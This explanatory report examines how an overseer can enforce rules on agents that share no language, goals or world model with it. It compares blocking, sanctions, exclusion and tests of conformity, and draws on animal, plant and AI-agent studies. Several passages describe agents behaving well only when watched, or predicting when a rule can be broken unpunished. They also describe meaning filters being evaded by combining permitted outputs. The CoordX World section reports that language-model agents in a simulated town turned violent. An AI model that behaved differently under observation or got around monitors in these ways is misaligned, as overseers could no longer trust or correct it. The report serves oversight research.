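# Enforcing norms on agents that share no language, goals or world model with the overseer

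## What enforcement is, and what each missing common ground takes away

Norm enforcement is what one party does to get others to follow a rule they would otherwise break. States enforce laws with police and fines, some animals attack group members that misbehave, and online marketplaces close the accounts of fraudulent sellers. Most theories of enforcement assume that the two sides can talk, that each has some idea of what the other wants, and that both see roughly the same world. An overseer may share none of this common ground with an animal, a microbe or a machine of unknown design. Some enforcement tools then stop working, while others work as well as before.

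An overseer is a party that wants a rule kept, can observe some of an agent's behaviour and can change some of its consequences. A norm is a standard that sorts behaviour in a group into permitted and not permitted, and that responses to violations keep in force. Many psychologists and philosophers would also require something more, such as a sense of acting together or beliefs about what other people expect. In *Human and nonhuman norms*, Andrews, Fitzpatrick and Westra (2024) require only a pattern of conformity that the community's own reactions maintain, whatever goes on inside those who conform. Their extreme case is the Mormon cricket, which marches in swarms. The swarm eats crickets that leave, and this maintains the pattern without any cricket needing to represent a rule.

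*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) applies this approach to artificial agents. On its account, a regularity in behavior is a norm only if the agents can affect one another, each has something at stake, and the others can affect that stake. A similar group must also have been able to settle on a different rule. If all the animals in a dry landscape drink at one pool, that isn't a norm, because the landscape explains it.

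A sanction is a consequence that someone imposes in response to an act to make such acts rarer or more frequent. Sanctions include rewards as well as penalties, as in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024). Direct enforcement changes what an agent can do, or what follows when it acts, without persuading or instructing it. Philosophers of coercion draw a related distinction. *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (Anderson, 2010) traces the now dominant view, that coercion is pressure on the will by means of threats, to Robert Nozick's 1969 work. *Coercion as enforcement* contrasts this with an older view that starts from the power to inhibit actions, by force among other means. A locked gate stops even an agent that cannot understand a threat and so cannot be pressured in the way Nozick had in mind.

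Suppose an agent of unknown design carries loads across a site it shares with people. The overseer has marked a strip of ground and wants the agent to stay off it, but the agent gains by crossing because that route is shorter. The overseer cannot tell the agent about the strip, and does not know what the agent's goals are or whether its model of the site distinguishes the strip from the ground around it.

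### Blocking and sanctioning

States enforce law by direct force and by punishing lawbreakers (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Computer scientists who study normative multi-agent systems, in which rules coordinate autonomous programs, make a similar distinction. *Regulated MAS* (Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, 2013) credits its technical form to Jones and Sergot. Regimentation, or blocking, makes a rule impossible to break, while regulation leaves agents able to break it but gets them to choose otherwise, usually through sanctions. Some authors use "enforcement" only for sanctions, but Yan and colleagues use it for both methods.

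Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, make the difference exact. They treat everything that can happen as a tree, with states of the world as its nodes and actions as its branches. A prohibition has the form

pre → [a] viol

which means that wherever the condition *pre* holds, doing *a* leads to a state with the label "violation". Let R be the set of steps from one state w to another state w′ that action *a* makes possible. Blocking replaces it with

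R′ = R − {(w, w′) : *pre* holds at w and *viol* holds at w′}

so the forbidden branch is gone. Sanctioning keeps the branch and lowers the payoff at its end until the agent does better on a permitted one. Their example is a robotic arm that gains by lifting a whole stack of blocks when its designer wants it to move only blocks with nothing on top. At the edge of the strip, likewise, the agent can go across or around, and across pays more. A fence removes the first option, while a penalty leaves it open and makes it pay less.

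A fence that an agent cannot pass will stop it even if it has no preferences, memory or notion of a rule. Blocking depends instead on the overseer, who has to control the place where the act would happen. Noriega and colleagues give the example of a bank, whose software can refuse to let an account go into overdraft but cannot keep the customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds. Grossi and colleagues mention a library's two-week deadline, which no barrier can make a borrower meet. Blocking also leaves no room for justified exceptions, an objection that *Governing Governance* (2017) illustrates with a driver who has to speed in an emergency.

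Sanctions need more from the agent. Yan and colleagues divide the enforcer's work into steps: detect an act that a norm covers, evaluate whether it complies, apply a sanction, check later whether the sanction had any effect, and revise the rules if necessary. An overseer can take all of these steps without the agent's understanding any of them. They do not explain, however, why the agent should act differently next time. Yan and colleagues describe an answer from earlier work by Fagundes and colleagues, whose self-interested agents compare the expected value of complying with that of violating, counting both the cost of a sanction and the probability of detection. For the strip, let g be what the agent gains by crossing, p the probability that the overseer detects it, and s what the sanction costs the agent. Crossing stops paying when

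p × s > g.

An overseer who can talk to a familiar kind of agent can announce p and s and estimate g fairly well. If the two lack a shared language, shared goals or a shared world model, part of this calculation becomes unreliable.

### Without a shared language

The overseer cannot announce the rule, and an agent cannot work out a norm from its surroundings. Anagnou and Salge cite survey data on sharecropping from over 300 Indian villages. Almost everyone within a village divided the harvest on the same terms, but the terms differed between villages with similar soil and rainfall, so a newcomer could not work out the local share by studying the land. The position of the strip is arbitrary in the same way.

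Much of the theory of normative systems assumes that this problem is already solved. Grossi and colleagues assume that agents know every norm as soon as it exists. Noriega and colleagues list a shared ontology (a common set of concepts) as a component that a regulated system needs, and their agents interact only through communicative acts. Their results about deterrence do not carry over unchanged to an agent that does not know the rule exists.

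Without a shared language, the overseer also cannot warn an agent before its first offence. *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) distinguishes three reactions to a violation: the sanction itself; a "tell", which is an explicit message about what the violator did and what may follow; and a "hint", such as visible coldness. The paper simulates a pandemic with 100 agents, in which healthy agents could force infected ones into quarantine. In an agent's learning, a tell had half the weight of an actual sanction and a hint had 30 per cent, so an agent could adjust before being quarantined. Norms emerged faster in societies with hints. These agents had none of the three gaps in any serious form, since they could interpret one another's signals, all signals were honest, and the designers had built in a penalty for breaking the norm. The experiment therefore shows what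 communication adds when the other conditions for enforcement are already met. Without communication, only the quarantine remains, and an agent can learn about it only by undergoing it.

The overseer also cannot make threats or promises. The agent has to estimate p and s from its own experience, and the overseer cannot assure it that the penalties will end once it keeps off the strip. The overseer cannot explain a penalty afterwards either, so an agent that loses power after crossing may attribute the loss to the time of day, the load or a fault in its battery.

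Even agents with excellent language do badly when nobody states the rule. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and Baek, 2026) studies normative competence, the ability to discern from interaction alone which norms a community enforces. The experimenters made access to a debate depend on invented norms and left language-model agents to discover them. Baseline agents failed to learn the norms, even though little common ground was missing: they shared the community's language, and learning the norms would have improved their accuracy. When other participants also had harmless quirks, the agents copied the quirks along with the rule, even when the experimenters penalised the copying.

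Some norms do not require language, though. *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company* holds that explicit norms, the kind that people discuss, require it, but that compliance and enforcement together are enough for implicit ones. For example, newcomers to a group of vervet monkeys would count as following a norm if they adopted the local food preference because residents rewarded it or punished the alternative. The residents would not have to intend that result.

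### Without shared goals

People often keep a rule because they care about what it protects. If the rule is to stay off a strip of ground because a cable is buried there, a worker who learns the reason will stay off the strip and also avoid digging beside it. An agent with no interest in the cable has no reason to avoid digging nearby, or to keep the rule when nobody is watching. Conformity without that interest may still be enough, depending on what the overseer needs.

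The overseer also loses the usual way of choosing a penalty. Fines and confinement work between people because almost everyone minds losing money or freedom. Towing the agent back to its starting point penalizes it if it is in a hurry to deliver, but helps it if it recharges there. Both g and s are measured on the agent's own scale, which the overseer cannot learn by introspection. Opposed goals are a smaller obstacle than unknown ones. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (LaCroix, 2022) reports that, according to economists who study delegation, a principal with full information could control even an agent whose aims conflict with its own.

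Anagnou and Salge offer a behavioural test that does not require knowing the agent's mind. An agent has a stake in something if it changes its behaviour when someone affects or threatens that thing. The overseer has to judge this by the agent's actions, because a language model may answer a sanction with an apology and a promise and then do the same again. If harsher sanctions change only the apology, they do not affect anything the model has a stake in. Anagnou and Salge also point out that most experiments on norms among language models avoid this difficulty by supplying the stake. In one naming game, the prompt told each agent to maximise its points, and the game gave 100 points for a match and deducted 50 for a mismatch. Such experiments show that agents can sustain a norm once they have a known goal, but the overseer of an unfamiliar agent cannot assume that it has one.

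### Without a shared world model

An agent can follow a rule about the strip only if it can tell the strip from the rest of the ground. An agent that divides the site by slope and friction may have no category that matches the painted strip. Even if the overseer penalizes every crossing, the agent may not connect the penalties to anything, or it may connect them to a category of its own that happens to overlap with the strip.

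The gap also misleads the overseer. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) describe a pedestrian who stands in a bicycle lane without knowing what it is. An observer who assumes that the pedestrian knows about the lane may conclude that they want to be hit by a bicycle. To test the idea, the researchers simulated walkers in grids with two goals, where some blocks had passable notches. Some walkers treated every block as solid, so in two of three grids they could not reach the goal they preferred and went to the other one. A program that inferred these walkers' preferences from their routes, assuming they understood the notches, gave a confident but wrong answer. A program that estimated both their preferences and their picture of the grid identified the preferred goal correctly.

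They also state how large the resulting error can become. Let T be the true probabilities of what follows each action and T̃ the probabilities that the agent plans with. If an observer ignores the difference, the loss in performance is at most

γ · |R|max / (1 − γ)² · max‖T − T̃‖₁

where |R|max is the largest reward at stake, γ (between 0 and 1) is the weight on the future, and the last factor is the largest disagreement about the consequences of any one action. With γ at 0.9 the multiplier γ/(1 − γ)² is 90, and with γ at 0.99 it is 9,900. A small difference in world models can therefore matter a great deal when the agent plans far ahead. For enforcement this means that the gaps compound. The overseer has to learn what the agent minds losing by watching it, and a wrong assumption about what the agent sees corrupts that inference.

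In the same study, a hundred human participants watched the walkers' routes, and their judgements were close to those of the program that allowed for the walker picturing the grid differently. But the experimenters asked them whether the walker knew about the notches, so they knew which misunderstanding to look for. An overseer facing an agent of unknown design has no list of possible misunderstandings to check.

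*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) concludes that people and AI systems must align their concepts before anyone tries to align their values. Direct enforcement can work with less conceptual alignment. A fence doesn't require the agent to have a concept of the strip, but the overseer must have thought of every way across. A sanction requires only that the agent make some distinction that matches the strip closely enough. If the agent responds to texture, the overseer can cover the strip with coarse gravel.

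### What has to remain

Overseer and agent must still share a world in which the overseer can see some of what the agent does and change some of what happens to it. This is a modest requirement. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) models agents that reason about whether to obey, yet the governing side of its design works from observable behaviour.

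Pea plants enforce something like a rule on bacteria with which they share no language, goals or world model. The bacteria live in the plant's root nodules and supply nitrogen in return for carbon, and a strain that fixes little nitrogen saves energy. Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues (2026), in *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia*, infected plants with pairs of strains that differed only in how much they fixed. After 28 days, nodules with a strain that fixed about 30 per cent of the normal amount held far fewer nitrogen-fixing cells when the plant's other strain fixed the full amount than when it fixed nothing. The bacteria still able to reproduce were smaller, a sign of starvation, but no fewer, though earlier work had found that their numbers collapsed by day 56. This works without any bacterium learning anything, because it affects which strains leave descendants.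 Its precision depends on what the plant can detect, and when a good and a bad strain shared a nodule, the plant treated both alike.

The measures available to an overseer differ in how much they require of the individual agent. In the table below, "preferences" means that the agent acts as if some outcomes were worse than others, "learning" means that past consequences change its later behaviour, and "foresight" means that it weighs a consequence before acting.

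| Measure | On the marked strip | What the agent must have |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | A fence that the agent cannot pass | Nothing |
| Exclusion or replacement | Removing an agent that crosses, or using another kind | Nothing |
| A cost during the act | Gravel that slows the agent for as long as it is on the strip | Preferences |
| A sanction after the act | A loss of power soon after each crossing | Preferences, learning |
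| A warning signal | A tone at the edge that reliably comes before the loss | Preferences, learning |
| A rare or late sanction | Occasional checks, with a penalty at the end of the week | Preferences, learning, foresight |
| An announced threat | "Cross and you lose a day's power" | Preferences, foresight, a shared language and the concept of the strip |

An overseer who knows nothing about the agent's design can rely only on the first two rows. Each row below them depends on an assumption about the agent that the overseer has to test against the agent's behaviour.

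## Deciding what would count as success: conformity, a learned rule or shared values

An overseer should choose its measure according to what it would accept as success. Conformity is the least demanding aim and requires only that the agent stay off the marked strip, for any reason. Rule learning requires the agent to learn the pattern behind the penalties and apply it in new situations, such as when the overseer marks a second strip. An agent with shared values would care about the cable under the strip and protect it even where nobody had marked the ground.

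An overseer can get conformity despite all three gaps, because a fence works without the agent's understanding or cooperation. An agent can learn a rule without a shared language if it learns from consequences, and without shared goals if the overseer controls something it wants. A different world model is a more serious obstacle, because the agent may learn a different rule from the one the overseer intended. If the overseer wants it to stay off two marked strips, but it has learned only to avoid the coarse gravel on the first, it will walk onto the second, which is marked only with paint. Shared values are the hardest to achieve. If the two sides start with different goals, the overseer has to change what the agent cares about, and it is not clear that anyone can do this without language.

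### Whether shared values require language

LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that linguistic communication is necessary for robust value alignment, at least where the values are complex. Alignment here means bringing an artificial system's objectives into line with human values. LaCroix does not think language is enough, since people who speak the same language often fail to align their values.

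LaCroix treats alignment as a principal-agent problem, the economists' name for what can go wrong when one party, the principal, delegates a task to another, the agent. LaCroix argues that conflicting interests are neither sufficient nor necessary for such a problem. A fully informed principal can use a contract to control even an opposed agent, and delegation can fail even when interests match perfectly. Suppose one player picks a number, another has to guess it, and both win a prize if the guess is right. The guess will still usually be wrong, because the guesser lacks information. LaCroix concludes that alignment is mainly a problem of getting information from one party to the other. Harder problems need richer channels, and only language can carry information to any degree of detail, because speakers can combine its parts into new messages without limit. The less common ground an overseer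 and an agent have, the richer the language they need, but a lack of common ground also makes a language hard to establish.

LaCroix also draws an analogy with the history of AI. In early symbolic systems, programmers wrote every rule for action by hand. This worked for simple tasks but failed on complex ones, which involve too many contingencies for anyone to list. Machine learning did better by having systems learn rules of action from data. But engineers still write the objective, the quantity that the system maximises, and LaCroix expects fixed objectives to fail as fixed rules did. Human values change over time, so a system needs some channel for updating its objectives as they do.

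Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from watching their behaviour, may not provide that channel. LaCroix argues that many different goals fit any given behaviour, that the method wrongly assumes people act optimally, and that asking someone what they want is much quicker than watching them. When the stakes are high, there may be no time to watch.

These are good reasons to want language, but they do not show that it is necessary. The analogy supports flexible objectives but does not show that the flexibility must come from language, and the point about speed shows only that language is useful. The point about ambiguity is stronger, but it also creates a difficulty for LaCroix, who compares it to the problem of rule-following in Wittgenstein and Kripke. That problem applies to words as much as actions, because any finite set of examples of how people use a word fits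 many possible meanings. People presumably get round it because they notice similar things and find similar things natural. An agent of unknown design may not share these tendencies, so even a language might convey less than LaCroix hopes.

Values can also coincide without being passed on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Normativity* (2026) describes an experiment by Sato and colleagues in which rats opened a door to let a distressed companion out of a compartment of water. When they could choose between the companion and food, they tended to free the companion first. Other researchers interpret the behaviour differently, but if the rats did care about their companions, the concern did not come from language. An overseer cannot assume that its values will coincide with those of an agent that has a different origin. The lack of a shared language is also not always permanent,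 since there are proofs that two parties can, under some conditions, begin to communicate without one.

LaCroix holds that the arguments at least make plausible the weaker claim that language is highly valuable for aligning values. That seems right, and it applies to rules too. In *NormGym* (2026), the language model GPT-5.6 Sol both completed its task and followed the norm 44.0 per cent of the time when the norm was unstated, and 90.7 per cent of the time when the experimenters told it the norm.

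The argument has little bearing on conformity. The contract in LaCroix's reasoning controls an agent whose values remain opposed to the principal's, so it produces conformity without alignment. It controls the agent through a schedule that ties payments to actions, and an overseer can put such a schedule into effect without announcing it, even though people normally write contracts in words.

Private information is still a problem, and LaCroix describes three kinds. The agent may know things about itself that the principal does not, such as how burdensome it finds a task. It may act where the principal cannot see. Or both may know what happened but be unable to prove it to a third party such as a court. An overseer can address each of these without language. The agent's choices reveal something about how burdensome it finds a task, and better sensors expose more of its actions. Proof to a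 third party matters only if a third party has to enforce the contract, and an overseer who can cut the agent's power can enforce it directly.

Simple rules are easier to learn from penalties than complex ones. LaCroix accepts that simple channels are enough to align simple values, and penalties are a simple channel. The agent gets at most one yes-or-no answer from each crossing, which is whether a penalty followed. Singling out one rule from 1,024 candidates takes at least ten such answers in the worst case, whereas one sentence could identify it at once. An agent may be able to learn "Keep off the painted ground" this way, but a rule with many exceptions is much harder. If ten yes-or-no features of a situation could matter, and the rule might treat every combination of them differently, the agent would have to try all 1,024 combinations.

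### How a sanction changes behaviour

What an overseer can expect from penalties depends on how penalties influence behavior, and researchers disagree about this even for people. In rational-choice theories, an agent identifies its options, estimates the consequences of each and picks the one with the highest expected value. A sanction can change that choice by changing the payoffs. Suppose two players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the cooperator it exploits earns 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If a sanction takes 3 from anyone who defects, a lone defector ends up with 2, less than the 3 from cooperating, and a player who defects against a defector ends up with −2, less than the 0 from cooperating. The sanction makes cooperation the better choice in both cases without changing either player's character.

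Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, oppose this approach but describe its varieties. In some versions the agent plans ahead. In others it keeps a running estimate of how well each action has turned out so far, which requires neither foresight nor language. The theory appeals to an overseer because it assumes little about the agent's mind. But, as Leibo and colleagues point out, the theorist has to supply the payoffs from outside. Small changes in how the payoffs are ranked can reverse a result, and the evidence rarely settles what they are. Determining the payoffs is even harder for an overseer dealing with an unfamiliar agent.

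Payoffs may not explain everything people do, either. The 2025 field study *A norm about harvest division is maintained by a desire to follow tradition* looked at how the Derung people share out what they grow together. They followed the customary division even where a different one would have paid better, which the study attributes to a wish to follow tradition rather than to policing. Someone who polices a norm by withdrawing help from a violator loses a partner, and someone who punishes directly may provoke retaliation. But the Derung farmers shared a language, goals and a world model. The study shows that a norm can last without sanctions among people who grew up with it, but it offers little guidance for dealing with a stranger.

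Rational-choice theories predict that an agent with no common ground with the overseer will conform only while the expected sanction outweighs the gain from breaking the norm. If the overseer stops the penalties, an agent that plans ahead will start breaking the norm as soon as it finds out. An agent that relies on running estimates of what each action yields may take longer, because it has to break the norm unpunished a few times before its estimate for doing so improves.

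Leibo and colleagues treat a sanction as information. They model a person as something like a large language model, with a network that culture has already trained and that completes patterns. Faced with a choice, this person in effect asks what someone like them does in a situation like this. A sanction is any information from other people that reverses the answer. Let *c* be the context, *b* the act that meets with disapproval, *a* the alternative and *s* the sanction. Then

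p(b | c) > p(a | c), but p(b | c, s) < p(a | c, s)

so that *b* was the likelier act until the sanction became part of the context. The definition does not mention pain or loss. If someone remarks to a friend that the prime minister has behaved disgracefully, the prime minister loses nothing, but the friend's idea of how prime ministers should behave may change. People also have to learn which signals express disapproval. Ostracism may be understood almost everywhere, while a rude gesture works only among people who recognise it.

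This theory accounts well for facts that are hard to explain with a simple payoff theory. People learn norms by watching what happens to others, follow well-practised norms while distracted, and acquire new preferences along the way. Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives affect behaviour, but hold that pattern completion explains the same effects more simply because it doesn't need a list of payoffs. The theory is simpler partly because a network trained on human culture has already absorbed a great deal about what people want and dislike, so the theorist can leave preferences out of the model. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that their approach explains less about how people develop before they acquire a culture.

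The theory does not cover an agent without that training. Leibo and colleagues conjecture that newcomers to a population will adopt its norms, but those newcomers have already been shaped by a culture. The theory gives no reason to expect an agent of unknown design to interpret a frown or a cut in power as disapproval of what it did, even if the cut leaves it with less energy.

Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, claims in *Alignment is social* (2025) that a person dropped into any human community, at any point in history, could work out its norms by observation. This ability is normative competence, which Hadfield distinguishes from knowing a list of norms, since a list would differ between communities and go out of date. Newcomers work out the norms largely by paying attention to what people punish. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield and her co-authors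 divide the ability into three parts: detecting a sanction, attributing it to a particular behaviour and adjusting later actions.

Each part can fail for a different reason: without a shared language, the agent may mistake a sanction for bad luck; without a shared world model, it may have no category for the forbidden act; and without shared goals, it may not mind the consequence. Hadfield's account is more promising here than that of Leibo and colleagues because its underlying model, developed with Barry Weingast, assumes only that agents maximise something, not that they have human minds. The claim about newcomers may not carry over, because someone who arrives in a strange village already knows what anger and exclusion look like, and an agent of unknown design may not.

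So Hadfield's account predicts that such an agent will learn rules if it can recognise the overseer's sanctions and connect them to its own acts. In the Hadfield-Weingast model, a group can agree on what to punish only if its standards are stable, general and clear. A lone overseer doesn't need anyone's agreement, but sanctions with these properties would also help the agent recognise them and connect them to its acts.

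Competence carries a risk, though, because an agent that can predict punishment can also predict when it could break a rule without being punished. The essay distinguishes competence from normative compliance, which is principled adherence to a community's rules. It illustrates the difference with Adam Smith's impartial spectator, an imagined observer through whose eyes a moral person judges their own conduct. While a merely competent agent tries to avoid being blamed, a moral person tries to avoid deserving blame, even for things that nobody will ever find out.

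The payoff account is the safest to plan with when the overseer knows almost nothing about the agent. If the overseer wants the agent to learn a rule, Hadfield's account describes which abilities to look for. The theory of Leibo and colleagues applies best to agents that have learned from human culture, such as language models, but those agents already share much of the common ground with the overseer that this report assumes is missing.

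### Whether avoiding penalties amounts to following a norm

An agent that keeps off the strip only because it loses power when it crosses resembles Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who cares about the law only to avoid its penalties. H. L. A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), objected that theories built around this figure leave out people who treat the law as a standard for their own conduct, an attitude he called the internal point of view. Shapiro, in *What Is the Internal Point of View?* (2006), explains it as a commitment to conform to the rule, criticise others who break it, leave other people free to make the same criticism, and use words such as "ought" and "wrong" in doing so.

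By this standard the agent does not accept the rule, but enforcement may still have succeeded. Hart allowed that a legal system may coerce large numbers of people who see no moral force in its laws, though at least its officials must accept the rules. On the site, the overseer holds the officials' position, and a rule about the strip can exist even if the agent is a thoroughgoing bad man.

Acceptance does not require a good motive, either. Shapiro notes that judges might apply the law just to collect their pay. Acceptance requires a standing disposition to use the rule as a guide, and Hart thought people could acquire that disposition for almost any reason, including long-term self-interest. Acceptance and avoidance therefore differ less than they first appear to. One agent might stay off the strip as a settled policy, because settled policies serve it well, while another calculates the odds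 of a penalty each time it approaches. They behave alike as long as penalties are reliable, but if they can see that the sensor is broken, the one that calculates will cross.

Hart's description of acceptance relies on evidence that the overseer mostly lacks. For example, the overseer can't hear the agent say "ought" if they share no language. An observer with no access to a group's attitudes can record only how often its members comply and what happens when they do not. Hart called this the extreme external point of view. The overseer starts from this position, and so does the agent when it tries to understand the overseer.

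Researchers who study animals are in a similar position. *In search of animal normativity* (Westra et al., 2024) uses the same minimal definition of a norm as Andrews and colleagues. The definition leaves open why individuals conform, so an agent that only avoids penalties can take part in a norm. Andrews and colleagues also rank the kinds of rule-following that can lie behind conformity, most of which do not depend on language. From lowest to highest, they are regularities that emerge from shared biology, as in the marching crickets; trial-and-error learning, which stores no explicit rule; mental maps and motor plans; rules that an individual represents as propositions; and rules that people state in a public language.

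Sceptics think this includes too much. *The emergence of human prosociality* (2014) accepts that primates follow rules that rest on sanctions, such as subordinates not taking food from dominants. But it attributes this to individual learning and fear of retaliation, and finds nothing general or binding in it. In the one experiment on third-party punishment that it could cite, chimpanzees were ready to collapse a food table when a thief had taken their own food, but dominant chimpanzees did not punish a thief who had robbed another chimpanzee, even one of their own relatives. *Social interdependencies* (2026) also finds little evidence that primates impose norms on others, and suggests that apparent group standards may often come from individuals who happen to respond in the same way.

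Vervet monkeys show how hard the question is to settle. Researchers taught some groups to prefer blue corn and others pink. Monkeys that moved to a group with the opposite preference switched colours, even though both were available. Andrews and colleagues list this among the possible animal norms, but they note that researchers generally do not know what happens to an animal that deviates in such cases, so nobody has shown that the group makes newcomers conform.

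Cleaner fish provide better evidence. They eat parasites off larger "client" fish but prefer the clients' mucus. Clients punish cleaners that take mucus, and male cleaners chase away females that do so, which Andrews and colleagues consider the clearest case of third-party punishment outside our species. Cleaners also cooperate more when other clients are watching. Cleaner and client share no language and have conflicting interests, although both can presumably tell mucus from parasites. Enforcement works between them, but behaving better when watched is what Holmes's bad man, who cares only about avoiding penalties, would do.

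Cecilia Heyes takes a position between the two sides. *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals* (Monsó and Moore, 2023) summarises her account of human norms as having three elements. People act to win approval and avoid disapproval, they react well or badly to what others do, and they pass judgement in normative language. Only the last needs language, so in *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company* Heyes allows for implicit norms in animals.

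Much of this dispute comes from treating two questions as one, whether a community has a norm and whether an individual accepts it. An overseer can answer yes to one and no to the other. The sceptics' requirements are still useful because they describe what conformity lacks. If the agent's behaviour extends to new cases, the agent has learned a rule. If it also follows the rule when no penalty is possible, it may have something closer to shared values.

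### A test for each aim

To test for conformity, the overseer counts how often the agent crosses the strip when it has a reason to, because staying off it without such a reason shows nothing. If the agent had 300 separate chances and took none, the overseer can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate of crossing is below 1 per cent. When there are no crossings, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of chances. The calculation assumes that future chances will resemble past ones, and it fails if the agent behaves well only when it detects observation. Some of the count should therefore come from sensors that the agent shows no sign of having noticed, and some from days when it had the most to gain by crossing.

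Testing whether the agent has learned a rule requires situations that the penalties never covered. The overseer marks a new strip on different ground and withholds the penalty there, so that the agent can't learn about the new strip from scratch. The overseer also picks a stretch of unmarked ground that resembles the old strip in texture and position. An agent that has learned the rule stays off the new strip on its first approach and crosses the unmarked ground freely. If it avoids both, it has learned something broader than the rule. To test for normative competence, the overseer can change the rule several times and count the penalties the agent needs to learn each version. A falling count suggests that the agent is getting better at learning the overseer's rules in general.

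Shared values are much harder to test for. Andrews and colleagues offer one behavioural sign of intrinsic motivation, which is that the individual acts in line with the norm at some sacrifice to itself, even without an audience. If the agent believes it is alone, this would count against fear and concern for reputation as motives, but it would not show what the agent values. To test that, the overseer needs a case in which following the rule no longer achieves its purpose. Suppose workers move the cable away from the strip and leave part of it exposed on unmarked ground. An agent that cares about the cable will avoid damaging it there, even though no penalty has ever applied to that ground.

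Even then the result is ambiguous. An agent that drives over the cable may not care about it, or may not recognise it as the thing that used to lie under the strip, and the overseer cannot ask which. If the agent goes round the cable, it may simply be avoiding obstacles. LaCroix's point that many goals fit the same behaviour applies fully here. Testing more cases, and more varied ones, can rule out some of the alternative explanations, but the overseer cannot list them all when the agent's design is unknown. Testing for shared values therefore requires far more assumptions about what the agent sees and wants than testing for conformity or a learned rule.

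## Measures that need no understanding from the agent: blocking, exclusion and replacement

An overseer who knows nothing about the agent can still aim for conformity, because some measures produce it without the agent's cooperation. Blocking prevents the forbidden act, exclusion removes the agent or the resources it runs on, and replacement substitutes better-behaved agents for worse ones. These measures work whether or not the agent remembers a penalty, minds it or connects it with the strip.

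A sanction depends on all these things, and when it fails, the overseer cannot easily tell which was missing. If an agent gets past a fence, the overseer only has to look for the gap. This is a reason to start with blocking when the agent is unfamiliar, although blocking has drawbacks that may later justify dropping it.

### What the overseer needs instead

The overseer needs a point that every route to the forbidden act passes through. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) describes three places to put a control on an AI agent: in the model, through training; around the agent, through prompts, monitors and similar tools; and at the "interaction point", where one agent's action takes effect on another. An overseer who did not build the agent cannot train it, and prompts require a shared language, but the overseer may still be able to control the interaction point.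 For the strip, that point could be the edge of the marked ground, or a gate further back if the agent has no other way in.

A barrier that fails some of the time is a different kind of measure, as the struggle between flowers and nectar robbers illustrates. Some insects cut through the side of a flower and take the nectar without collecting pollen, and a plant can toughen its petals where they cut. Ågren, Davies and Foster (2019), in *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation*, model this contest between parties that have no common language and partly opposed interests. Let *a* be the share of attempts that the flower defeats, *c* the cost of cutting and *v* the cost of a proper visit. An insect that fails to cut through has to make a proper visit as well, so robbing pays only while

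c + a × v < v, or a < 1 − c/v.

If cutting into a flower takes half as much effort as a proper visit, robbing stops being the easier option once the flower defeats half of all attempts. But this deters the insects only if they respond to the added effort, either by learning or by evolving. Likewise, a fence that stops the agent 60 per cent of the time mostly makes getting through harder, so it depends on the agent's preferences in a way that only a complete barrier avoids.

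The overseer also needs a test of the act that always returns a yes or a no. In CoordX, the protocol that Hyland-Wood and colleagues studied, every action is a signed entry in a record, and a short document called a type determines which entries are valid. Types can contain only rules that a computer is certain to finish checking. These rules can therefore depend on which tool an agent called, which agent called it and how many times it had done so before, but not on whether a permitted message misleads the reader. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite work by Glukhov and colleagues on why filters for meaning are unreliable. Whether an output has a forbidden meaning can be undecidable, which means that no procedure answers the question correctly in every case, and an attacker can build a forbidden output out of permitted ones.

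A sensor on the site can test the rule "no part of the machine may be inside these coordinates", but not "do not endanger the cable", because the danger depends on the load, the soil and what the machine does next. The overseer therefore has to replace the rule's purpose with a boundary it can check, and the two will not match perfectly. But the test uses only the overseer's own categories, so it works whatever categories the agent uses.

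If no such point exists, the overseer may be able to control entry or resources. Controlling entry works only if the overseer can tell at that stage which agents will behave badly. *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis* found that pea plants could not distinguish nitrogen-fixing strains of rhizobia, the bacteria in their root nodules, from non-fixing strains before the nodules formed. Underwood and Poole (2026), in *Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential*, explain that the bacteria induce a nodule before they start to fix nitrogen, so the plant cannot judge them at entry and instead controls their supply of nutrients afterwards. An overseer who inspects a machine at the site entrance has the same problem if the machine behaves badly only near the strip.

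Social bees show the advantage of controlling resources early. Honeybee workers raise new queens in special cells, so larvae can't determine their own caste. Ågren and colleagues report that in some stingless bees, larvae can. About a fifth of the female larvae become queens, far more than the colony needs, and the workers kill them as they emerge. Both methods limit the number of queens, but the stingless bees first spend food and space raising the queens they kill.

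### Blocking against sanctions in CoordX World

Hyland-Wood and colleagues compared blocking with sanctions in CoordX World, a simulated town they described in November 2026. They modelled it on Emergence World, in which the company Emergence AI had let language-model agents live together under a constitution that nobody enforced. The version with Grok models had turned violent and lost all ten agents within four days. The original program was not public, so they rebuilt the town from published prompts, character profiles and logs, and tuned it until it behaved similarly.

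They carried out four studies with 79 main runs, and registered each study's hypotheses and conditions before its first main run. Each run had ten agents with different profiles, all using the same Grok model, and lasted two or three game days. Each living agent took a turn every game hour and could use 39 tools to move, talk, work, vote and so on. Four of the tools were crimes: punching, intimidating, stealing and arson. The agents shared a language and a basic picture of the town with the overseer, and their prompts truthfully described how enforcement worked. Of the three gaps, only different goals played a part, mostly in one agent called Anchor, whose profile included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict".

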